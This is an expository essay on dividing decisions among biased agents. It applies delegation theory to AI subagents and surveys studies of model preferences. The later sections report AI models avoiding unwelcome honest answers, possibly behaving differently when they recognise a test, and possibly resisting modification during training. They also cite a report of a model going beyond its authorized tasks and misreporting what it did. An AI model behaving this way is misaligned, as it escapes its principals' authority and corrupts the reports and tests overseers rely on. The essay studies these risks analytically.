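Collusion is harder to rule out. Both managers want to spend 10,000 more on advertising. They can get this if the head of production overstates the difference by 10,000 and the head of sales overstates the total by the same amount, which cuts each manager's loss from 2 to 1. The agreement needs enforcement, because each would do even better by telling the truth while the other lied. The same problem arises whenever two experts' biases don't lie on one line, which is the condition that makes Battaglini's method work. Some change then brings both experts closer to what they want, so they have a reason to collude.

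### One agent with many decisions

The owner can also use this idea with a single agent. Suppose the engineer sets the launch dates of two products. The right date for each is equally likely to be any date in the next 80 weeks, independently of the other. He would delay both by the same amount, so he agrees with her about the gap between the dates. She can require the two dates, counted in weeks from now, to add up to 80, the average total of the right dates, and let him choose them.

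He picks weeks 25 and 55 whether the right dates are weeks 20 and 50 or weeks 30 and 60. The products launch five weeks late in the first case and five weeks early in the second, but the gap between them is always right. The size of his bias doesn't matter, because he can't delay one product without bringing the other forward.

More products make the total easier to predict. On the scale from 0 to 1, let θᵢ be the right date for product i and θ̄ the average of the right dates for all n products. If the chosen dates must average ½, the engineer picks

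θᵢ + ½ − θ̄

for each product, and the owner's expected loss per product is 1/(12n). (This assumes that she lets him go outside the 80 weeks when necessary.) With two products the loss is half of what it would be if she ignored him, with ten it is a tenth, and it approaches zero as the number grows. If his bias is only four weeks, she needs 34 products before this beats giving him a free choice. If it is 24 weeks, two are enough to beat the best separate caps.

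Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2026) describes the general results behind this. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that linking many independent copies of a decision can bring the outcome close to efficient on average. Frankel (2016) showed for delegation that a suitable limit on a weighted total brings the average payoff close to the first best, provided the uncertainty about each decision is bounded.

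Quotas do the same for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a manager reviews 100 proposals, each equally likely to be good or bad. He would like to approve them all, but cares more about the good ones. If the owner lets him approve exactly 50, he picks the good ones first. The number of mistakes he makes is the difference between the number of good proposals and 50, which averages about four. Without the quota, he would approve about 50 bad ones.

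Linking works badly when the decisions share a source of uncertainty. If a shortage of test equipment delays every product, a fixed total is wrong for all of them at once. With a correlation of 0.2 between the right dates, the loss per product never falls below 0.0167, however many products there are. That is more than six times the loss from free choice with a four-week bias.

The owner also has to know how the agent's bias differs between decisions. If the engineer would delay one product by 4 weeks and another by 12, a fixed total lets him move the first date 4 weeks earlier and the second 4 weeks later. She can prevent this by giving the second date three times the weight of the first in the total, but only if she knows the ratio of the biases.

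A fixed total is not always the best way to link two decisions. She could instead set a maximum for the total and let the engineer choose freely below it. The following table gives her expected loss per product for two products, with the caps set at their best levels:

| Bias | Separate caps | Fixed total | Capped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (4 weeks) | 0.0023 | 0.0417 | 0.0024 |
| 0.10 (8 weeks) | 0.0087 | 0.0417 | 0.0091 |
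| 0.20 (16 weeks) | 0.0293 | 0.0417 | 0.0259 |
| 0.30 (24 weeks) | 0.0540 | 0.0417 | 0.0366 |
| 0.50 (40 weeks) or more | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |

Kleiner works out the best possible arrangement for this case. When the bias is at least 40 weeks, separate delegation is worthless, and the best the owner can do is fix the total and let the engineer choose the gap. For smaller biases, the best delegation set has a curved edge and does better than any of the arrangements in the table. The engineer can still get a later date for one product by accepting an earlier date for the other, but how much earlier depends on which dates he chooses.

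Kleiner looks for the best arrangement by describing each one by the payoff it gives the agent in every state of the world. Without money, the agent can never get more than he would from a free choice. His payoff must also be a convex function of the state, because he always picks the best option on offer. Kleiner proves that some arrangement can produce any payoff function that meets both conditions. Because the agent dislikes risk, the owner can lower his payoff without fining him by making the outcome risky. She may want to do this on a matter where they agree and she cares little, making him accept an unpredictable result there in return for a later launch.

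With two products and a fixed total, the owner doesn't need to promise not to interfere. The engineer's choice reveals the gap between the right dates, but her best estimate of their total is still 80 weeks, so she doesn't want to change what he chose. She could also ask him for the gap and set the dates herself. If she caps the total instead of fixing it, she does need the promise, because he chooses freely below the cap.

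### Giving up one decision to learn about another

When two decisions depend on the same fact, the principal can delegate the first, infer what the agent knows from what he does, and use that to make the second. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) attributes this idea to Gautier and Paolini (2002), among others.

For example, suppose two products need the same testing, and the right launch date for both is either week 40 or week 46, with equal probability. The engineer knows which date is right but wants to launch four weeks after it. If the owner asks him, he always says week 46, because even when the right date is week 40, he wants week 44, which is closer to 46 than to 40.

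Now suppose she lets him choose the date for one product and then sets the date for the other herself, treating any choice before week 50 as a sign of short testing. He prefers week 44 for his product if testing is short and week 50 if it is long. Pretending that short testing is long would mean launching his product in week 50 instead of week 44. That would increase his loss on his own product by 36 squared weeks and reduce his loss on hers by only 12. He therefore chooses honestly, and she gets the date for her product exactly right.

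Her total loss is 16, all of it on the product whose date she let him choose. It would be 18 if she launched both products in week 43 without consulting him, and 32 if she let him choose both dates. But the more she plans to use his information, the more reason he has to distort it. If four later products depended on the same testing time, he would exaggerate, because he would gain 48 and lose only 36.

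Alonso studies a subtler effect, in which the principal and the agent decide at the same time, so she can't learn from his choice. Suppose the head of production knows how strong demand will be, and the firm has to set its advertising and its production capacity. Write θ for demand, y₁ and y₂ for the two levels, and c for how they interact. The owner's profit is a constant plus

−(y₁ − θ)² − (y₂ − θ)² + 2cy₁y₂.

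The activities are complements if c is positive, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, and substitutes if c is negative. The head of production overreacts to demand and has (1 + a)θ in place of θ.

If the owner sets both capacity and advertising, the agent wants her to believe that demand is higher than it is by a fraction a. If he sets capacity himself, this fraction becomes a/(1 + c(1 + a)). It is smaller when capacity and advertising are complements, because she expects him to build too much capacity and raises advertising in response, so he has less need to exaggerate. When they are substitutes, she cuts advertising in response to the extra capacity, and he exaggerates more to make up for it.

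Take a = 0.25 and c = 0.4 or −0.4. By Alonso's formulas, in the most informative equilibrium:

| | Uncertainty left after he reports | Owner's loss compared with setting both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sets both levels | 25% | – |
| Shared control, complements | 18% | 14% lower |
| Shared control, substitutes | 40% | 30% higher |

Giving him both decisions would leave her with the same loss as keeping both, so for complements sharing control is the best of the three arrangements. Alonso finds that sharing is best only when the conflict is too large for full delegation but too small for her to keep both decisions. This range widens as the complementarity gets stronger. For substitutes, one person should always make both decisions. One person should also make both when the agent wants to understate demand, because his reports are less informative to begin with.

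Better information is the only reason to share control in this model. If the quality of the agent's reports didn't depend on who decides what, sharing would never be strictly better than both alternatives. This result depends partly on his bias being the same for both activities. If he were much less biased about one of them, she might let him decide that one even if that didn't improve his reports.

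### Competing advisers

So far the owner has had to know the direction of each expert's bias to decide whom to ask about what. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems, each with its own goals, and relies on competition among them instead. She then chooses an action herself. The AI systems never receive decision rights, so the results are about advice, not delegation.

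Each adviser, or the company behind it, first commits to a conversation rule that determines how it will respond to anything the user says. This is meant to resemble releasing a fixed version of a language model. The user knows the rules and decides how to use the advisers. The advisers all have the same information and care only about the user's action and the state of the world.

The main assumption is that some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities is close to the user's. Let u be her utility and Uᵢ that of adviser i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant k, such that

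|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + k − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. For example, suppose several drug companies each offer doctors a diagnostic model that prefers good treatments but also favours the company's own drug. If the companies' preferences for their own products cancel out, the average of the models' utilities is the doctor's, although none of the models is aligned with her.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves:

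- If she talks to all the advisers and uses their answers optimally, she does at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned adviser. This requires that such an adviser could get her to learn her best action.
- If she simply reports her current estimates and then chooses with some randomness, favouring better actions, she still gets close to the first best. Her information and the advisers' must largely overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.
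- If she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one, she again does at most 2ε worse than with an aligned adviser. This needs no assumption about how the information is distributed.

The proof for the user who picks one adviser is by contradiction. Suppose she does more than 2ε worse than she would with an aligned adviser. Then any of the actual advisers could get her to pick it by adopting the aligned adviser's conversation rule, and the outcome would be the same whichever of them did it. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The weighted mix of their utilities is therefore at least as high under the current outcome. But this mix is within ε of her own utility, apart from the constant, so she does at most 2ε worse.

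The guarantee for the user who chooses with some randomness is weak in practice because it can require an extremely long conversation. By the formula of Collina and colleagues, keeping her losses from estimation errors and from randomness to 0.1 each takes more than 10²⁴ rounds, even if she has only two possible actions. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

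Competition is essential to all three results. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, which is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. Suppose each lawyer acts as if he were the only one advising her. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge will convict without more information. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still leaves her willing to acquit. She averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, while full information would give her 2.

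To test the assumption about weighted mixes, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated the scores as the user's utility. They created 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. With average human film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 75%, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

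A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. This is consistent with the theorems, which require only that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them. A bigger gap is that the experiments measure average error, while the theorems require the mix to be close to the user's utility for every action and state, so a mix could do well on average and still be far off in the cases that matter to her.

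Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition in small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, much of the improvement came from adding a second adviser.

The number of advisers she needs depends on the source of their errors. If each adviser's utility is a separate attempt to copy hers, with independent random errors, the average of their utilities approaches hers as the number of advisers grows. With ten actions and ten states, by the formula of Collina and colleagues, 415 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. The guarantee then limits her loss to 0.2. Fewer advisers may be enough, but if they all share the same error, no number is enough, because averaging doesn't remove it.

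With squared losses, the weighted-mix condition holds exactly when the advisers' biases, multiplied by suitable weights, add up to zero. An engineer who wants to launch four weeks late and a head of sales who wants to launch four weeks early satisfy it. The two managers with biases (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't, because both want more advertising. Two biased experts can't satisfy both this condition and Battaglini's, because their biases can cancel only if they lie on one line. The owner could meet both conditions by adding a head of finance who wants to spend 10,000 less on advertising than she does but agrees with her about testing. Weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ then make the three biases cancel.

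Cancelling biases also protect her against collusion by the whole group. If every adviser with a positive weight prefers another outcome, the weighted mix of their utilities is higher there, and so is her own utility. A smaller group might still agree on a change that hurts her.

Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylized. They assume that the advisers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. The analysis also depends on the advisers committing to a conversation rule. If they could adapt their answers as they went along, models of cheap talk would fit better, and two experts with opposite biases on a single decision would no longer be sure to reveal everything. A mix of advisers that suits one user may also not suit another.

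### Agents who always disagree

All these methods rely on some common ground between the principal and either one agent or a mix of agents. In the extreme case, two departments compete for a single budget. The owner wants to fund the product with the higher return, but each department wants the budget for its own product, whatever the facts are.

Suppose each department knows only the return on its own product, and the two returns are independent. A department will always make whatever report gives it the best chance of winning. Its chance therefore can't depend on what it knows. Let q be the overall probability that product A wins under some rule, and let E(A) and E(B) be the average returns on the two products. The owner's expected return is then

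qE(A) + (1 − q)E(B),

which is never more than the larger of the two averages. She does just as well by funding the product that looks better in advance, without asking anyone.

The owner can do better if each department knows something relevant to the other's product. Suppose each department observes one yes-or-no fact, the two facts are independent, and yes and no are equally likely. Product A is better when the answers match and product B when they differ, so the owner funds A if the two reports match and B if they don't. Each department then has a 50% chance of getting funded whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. If both tell the truth, the owner always picks the better product.

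But the departments have no reason to tell the truth either. If department B knew what department A was going to report, it would report the opposite and win every time.

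## Do learned AI agents have preferences a principal can rely on?

A principal can also divide a task among AI subagents, which are AI systems that each receive one part of a task from a person or another AI system. Most are built on large language models, which are trained on a huge body of text and then on feedback. The theorem on dividing decisions assumes that every agent has a complete and consistent ranking of the outcomes, that the ranking never changes, and that the principal knows it. Nobody writes such a ranking into a language model, so only experiments can show whether the model has one.

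A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore say that it prefers A to B if it chooses A more often than B. In this sense, a model can have preferences whether or not it has feelings.

### Complete and consistent rankings

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes, in both orders and usually ten times, and asked which it would prefer. They used some of each model's choices to score the outcomes, then checked how well the scores predicted its other choices.

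The predictions were better for larger models, which were also more decisive. To measure consistency, Mazeika and colleagues took three outcomes at random and looked for a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models' answers formed cycles less than 1% of the time.

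Even large models had no clear preference between some outcomes. In those cases, GPT-4o tended to pick the option labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the option labeled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. The order of the options can therefore settle a decision that a principal delegates to such a model.

Forced choices may hide how common indifference is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" about concrete scenarios when they had those options. A subagent that has to act can't give either answer, so forced choice is the right test for delegation, but some of the resulting choices may have trivial causes.

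Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent the models are. They turned 100 of the same outcomes into ladders of seven versions, ordered from worst to best. For example, a ladder about a new medicine might run from slightly easing a symptom to curing the disease. They compared each version 20 times with each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

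Across 16 model configurations, this held for all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model that had only been pretrained to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So a model might prefer the cure to the weaker medicine and the weaker medicine to a new park, but still prefer the park to the cure.

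Larger models did no better in this test. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1% and 74.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test counts a single small dip anywhere on the ladder as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction. But a model that always chose the ladder's outcome, or never did, would pass even though the steps had no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 responded little to the steps, which may partly explain its high score. The results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because outcomes picked at random are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together.

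Delegation needs less consistency than the theorem assumes. The principal's favourite is stable if each agent chooses it over every alternative within its share, even if the agent's preferences among the other alternatives are circular. An agent that controls one policy with two values makes only one comparison, so its preferences can't be circular. Circular preferences can still stop the agents from reaching her favourite, because an agent that has them may have no best change to make. If a policy has three or more values, she should test the agent's choice from the whole list, since a model that picks her value in every pair might not pick it when offered all of them.

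### Wording, context and role

A principal who has tested a model needs it to make the same choices when the prompt looks different. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasing and different option labels, and in the middle of long software logs. Each model's preference rankings remained highly correlated across these variations.

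This is reassuring about a ranking as a whole, but the principal depends on a few particular comparisons, and two highly correlated rankings can still differ on those. The software logs were also unrelated to the choices, whereas a subagent usually decides with the rest of the task in its context. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested a more relevant change by naming the values behind each action in a set of everyday dilemmas. Larger models were generally more likely to keep their original decision.

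Giving a model a role can greatly change its preferences. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues began each question with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden". The model's rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The agent in the theorem is therefore the model together with its instructions. If another AI system writes the instructions, the principal may not know which agent she is delegating to.

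Different models tend to have similar preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, compared 20 models from ten providers and found that the correlation between their rankings of question types was typically about 0.79. For types of professional work, it was 0.5 to 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings become more similar as the models become more capable. If one model would change the principal's favourite outcome, another probably would too, so switching providers may not help. She could try giving her agents different roles to make them more varied, but the experiment with politicians only included questions about outcomes, so it doesn't show that a model will act on its role's ranking when it does real work.

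### Do stated preferences predict actions?

A principal needs to know what a model will do, not only what it says it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option the model had ranked highest. The largest models chose their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many options, but not reliable enough for a principal who has to predict several agents at once.

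*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that these choices were still hypothetical. A model told that it controls a runaway trolley has no reason to think the trolley exists. The match between stated preferences and choices also depends heavily on the question format. According to *Mind the Gap*, letting models give neutral answers when they state their preferences makes those preferences match their forced choices in scenarios much better. Letting them give neutral answers in the scenarios lowers the correlation to around zero or below.

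Wang and colleagues had each model do the task it picked, so its choices had consequences. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

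In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimates imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time. A principal who let a model decide which problems to investigate might therefore hear less about the problems she would rather not have. The 14% figure is approximate because the models disagreed somewhat about which questions had unwelcome honest answers.

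More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Without the models that strongly favored whichever option came in a particular position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, which is too weak to rule out chance.

A principal might try to save effort by asking a language model to predict what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such predictions are consistent with each other. For example, someone who would pay 100 for one item and 60 for another should be willing to pay 40 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers conclude that no single utility function (one consistent set of scores) can faithfully summarize the models' answers.

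A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would at work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it weakens all such measurements. Wang and colleagues accept that it could have influenced their results but think the risk is smaller than in most tests, because their models had to do the tasks they chose and it was far from obvious which choice a tester would approve of. The second reason is weaker when a principal tests for something she plainly cares about, such as whether a model will report its own mistakes. The model can then guess which answer she wants, so she learns how it behaves when it suspects a test rather than how it behaves at work.

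### Training in place of contracts

An incentive contract changes what an employee gains by acting on his preferences, but not the preferences themselves. The closest counterpart for an AI system is training on reward, in which a developer scores the model's behavior and adjusts its internal settings to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward to an incomplete contract. A reward can't fully capture what people value, so an agent that follows it exactly may do something nobody wanted. Law and social norms fill many of the gaps in contracts between people, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their rewards in a similar way.

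Training is not quite like paying a bonus, because it changes the agent's preferences. If the head of production stops receiving a bonus for new designs, he goes back to the old one. An AI model trained with rewards to choose new designs may keep choosing them after the rewards stop. In terms of the delegation model, the developer has replaced one agent with another. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that nobody can modify the agent's utility function in most economic models, whereas an AI developer can do so in response to the AI's earlier actions. The agenda suggests treating the possible training environments as the range of contracts available to the principal.

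A principal without incentive contracts assigns fixed models to tasks. Anyone who uses a model but cannot retrain it is in this position.

A principal who can train a model can also try to change its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 choices to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. The delegation theorem suggests that training could aim for less, because the model would only have to agree with the principal about the decisions she gives it.

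Training can also have unintended results. Wang and colleagues point out that developers train models to be helpful assistants, yet the models avoid tedious work that many users want done. The researchers had no versions of the models from before this training to compare, so they can't say where the preference comes from. UK AISI also raises the possibility that a model aware that it is being trained will try to avoid modification. It might behave well only until training ends, like an agent who lies about his preferences to get an assignment.

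A principal who can't retrain a model could still try to motivate it by promising an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first ranked outcomes by each model's preferences, and the ranking predicted 94% of the model's other choices. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

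The promise made no clear difference. The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed how important it was to do well. Such instructions are not an incentive contract, because the model gets nothing for following them. When success would fund something harmful, the work got worse, and the judges preferred it to work with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time.

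So a principal loses little by giving up contracts of this kind with these models. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They also measured how well the models wrote, not what the models chose when given a decision to make. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A ranking of a model's preferences might therefore be a poor guide to its effort but still help predict its delegated choices.

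UK AISI also asks which actions a contract can cover when a principal delegates to an AI that may be misaligned. It cites Carroll (2015), who showed that when a principal doesn't know everything an agent could do, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of what the agent produces. The result assumes that no available action could severely harm the principal, and UK AISI doesn't want to assume this about AI. The delegation theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that each policy has a known list of possible values and that an agent can change nothing else.

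Another question on the agenda is how training AI systems to ignore the future would affect safety and usefulness. If such training also stopped models from anticipating each other's replies, they would behave more like the agents in the theorem.

### How much misalignment is acceptable

A principal will rarely know a model's preferences exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when she should delegate anyway. In the paper's setup, she either makes a decision herself or hands all of it to an agent. She is uncertain about the agent's values, its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth) and its reach (which options and problems it can access).

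Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal can rationally delegate every decision she could ever face only if she would agree with the agent about every choice once she learned exactly what it believes and values. More precisely, whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too.

A single possible disagreement is enough to break this condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is of a type that would choose action b where the principal would want action a, and a is worth 10 more to her than b. Consider a decision between two options that have the same result unless the agent is of this type, in which case one leads to a and the other to b. She loses 1 on average by delegating this decision. The decision is artificial, but a principal who delegates everything has to delegate this one too.

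A principal can accept much more disagreement with an agent if she delegates only one kind of decision to it. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box or leave it closed. The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it closed gives her 0. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average.

She could instead let Bob decide. He first looks into another box and sees one of the two values that hers does not contain. The remaining two values average 5.5 if he sees −5, 1.5 if he sees 3 and −1 if he sees 8. If he shared her values, he would leave her box closed only after seeing an 8, and she would get 2.33 on average.

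But Bob also likes or dislikes opening boxes. He is equally likely to value opening at 4 more than Alice does or at 3 less, and she doesn't know which. If it is 4 more, he always opens the box and she gets 2.00. If it is 3 less, he opens it only after seeing −5 and she gets 1.83. Her average is 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding herself. (Herrmann and colleagues make a mistake in adding up Bob's score, but their conclusion is the same.)

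The example can also be used to find out how much misalignment would be harmless:

| Extra value Bob puts on opening | When he opens the box | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5.5 | Never | 0 |
| Between −5.5 and −1.5 | After seeing −5 | 1.83 |
| Between −1.5 and 1 | After seeing −5 or 3 | 2.33 |
| Above 1 | Always | 2.00 |

If Bob's misalignment is between −1.5 and 1, it does not harm Alice because it never changes what he does. If she thinks that he is either in this range or dislikes opening by 3, she should delegate as long as the probability that he is in the range is more than a third.

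With a different box, the same small misalignment would hurt her. Suppose Bob values opening the box 0.5 more than she does, and after he looks, the average payoff is −0.3. He opens it, though she would rather he didn't. A box like this exists for any bias, however small, so delegating everything is much harder to justify.

An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can also make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice can face any of three boxes with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed and gets 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but may also face two better boxes, with averages of 2.5 and 5, so he gets 1.90 on average. Alice would still gain from using him if he charged a fee of 1. Greater reach can also be dangerous, because an agent may have access to much worse options than Alice does.

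Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes its expected utility, though they acknowledge that neural networks may have inconsistent preferences. They argue that if delegating everything to a rational agent requires near-perfect alignment, delegating everything to an opaque one will be harder still. This is plausible, but to delegate a single kind of decision, the principal only needs to know what the agent will choose in that kind of case, even if it isn't rational in general.

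They also suggest that she could learn this by trying both delegating and deciding herself, and gradually favouring whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, this method led to the right policy across a range of cases. It is a poor method when one bad decision could be disastrous.

### Testing a model on a divided task

None of these experiments involves a decision that a principal has divided among several models. A test of the theorem's stability condition could use an ordinary task, such as releasing a software update. Suppose the manager in charge leaves three decisions to AI subagents:

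- whether to keep the current code library or switch to a new one;
- whether to test every feature or only those that have changed;
- whether the release notes list known faults at the top, list them at the end or leave them out.

The principal plans to give each of three decisions, which together have 12 possible outcomes, to a separate subagent. She wants the current library, full testing and the faults at the top. Full testing involves tedious work, and putting the faults at the top involves unwelcome facts. The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* tended to avoid both, so her plan has a real chance of failing.

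To test the second subagent, the principal would give it the actual code, with the current library in place and the faults already at the top of the notes. She would let it choose how much to test and then have it run those tests. Its instructions must not reveal which option she prefers, or she would be measuring its obedience rather than its preferences. In practice she would state every wish she could, so she needs to know how the subagent decides when she hasn't stated one. She would test the other two subagents in the same way, each time setting the remaining decisions as she wants them. The subagent that writes the notes should see its three options together.

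The principal would repeat each test many times, varying the wording, the order of the options and the amount of earlier work in the prompt. If a subagent makes the choice she would make in all of 300 independent runs, she can be 95% confident that it would choose differently less than 1% of the time under the same mix of conditions.

Even a low rate of departure matters if the subagents can keep revising their decisions. If each of the three departs from her choice 1% of the time, there is a 97% chance that all of them stick to it through one round, but only a 74% chance that they do through ten. A subagent that departs will probably switch back on its next turn, but by then another may have reacted to the change. With agents like these, a local equilibrium usually lasts but can still change.

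She should also test an arrangement she expects to fail. For example, if a model usually tests only the changed features, she could put it in charge of testing and see whether the final outcome changes as predicted. If it doesn't, the separate tests don't reliably predict what happens when the subagents work on the same release. Starting some runs from settings other than her favourite would show whether the subagents can reach it or only keep it once it is in place.

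Finally, she would compare what the subagents chose in the trials with what they choose in real releases. If a subagent chose full testing in all 300 trials but in only 45 of its first 50 real releases, she should rely on the figure from real releases. The subagent may have recognized that the trials were tests, or real releases may differ from the trials in some way she missed.

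## Do AI subagents decide separately and within their assigned authority?

The software manager's plan can fail even if every subagent makes the choice she wants when she tests it. The subagent in charge of testing might also edit the release notes, or the three might agree on a different release that they all prefer. The theorem assumes neither happens. In a real AI system, whether either happens depends on what access the developer gives the agents and on how the models behave.

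### How current systems divide work

In a common design, a coordinating model, or orchestrator, splits up a task, gives the parts to subagents and combines their results. CrewAI, a toolkit for building such systems, works this way, according to the blog Better Than Good. LangGraph, another toolkit, links the agents in a network. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets one agent hand control to another, so only one is in charge at a time.

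Agents can also work as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents received identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated separate computer), and they could coordinate on a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decisions. In another experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, using a forum and a shared code repository.

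None of these designs quite fits the theory's definition of an organizational structure. A handoff transfers control of the whole task instead of dividing it. An orchestrator can usually reject or redo a subagent's work, so it can overrule every decision it delegates. If it rarely checks that work closely, the subagents still have real authority, like the employees of an overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. But if it does check and has its own preferences, the principal's favourite outcome survives only if the orchestrator prefers it to every alternative it could substitute. The software release has 11 such alternatives, so the principal again needs a single agent who agrees with her about the whole outcome.

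Telling agents who does what may also change little. In the game experiment, some groups received a list of teams to form, and others had a "CEO" agent that handed out assignments. Anthropic found that neither made much difference compared with telling the agents to work together, and the games were bad in every case.

The choice of model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and made conflicting changes, many of which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to files they had written themselves. This is close to what the theory requires, although nobody had assigned them those files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

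### When an agent can change more than its share

An AI subagent has instructions about what it should change and permissions that determine what it can change. In the theory, these are the same. If the permissions are wider and the agent ignores its instructions, the principal has to consider everything the agent can change rather than the part it was assigned.

Let eᵢ be the set of policies that agent i can in fact change, including its own share. The principal's favourite x is then stable only if, for every agent i,

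x ≻ᵢ y for every vector y ≠ x that differs from x only in policies belonging to eᵢ.

This is the condition in Theorem 3.1 with reach in place of shares, and the sets may now overlap. In the software release, subagents that keep to their own decisions must agree with the manager on four comparisons in total. If all three can edit the whole release, each must prefer the manager's favourite to all 11 alternatives, a total of 33 comparisons. Dividing the task then gains the manager nothing, because any subagent that meets this requirement would choose her favourite if she put it in charge of everything.

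The manager needs either tight permissions or subagents that respect their instructions. Recent tests give her reason to doubt that subagents will do so. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October launch partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests, the model also misreported what it had done.

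Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. A principal who picks the subagent that completes the most tasks may therefore pick one that is more likely to take over other subagents' decisions.

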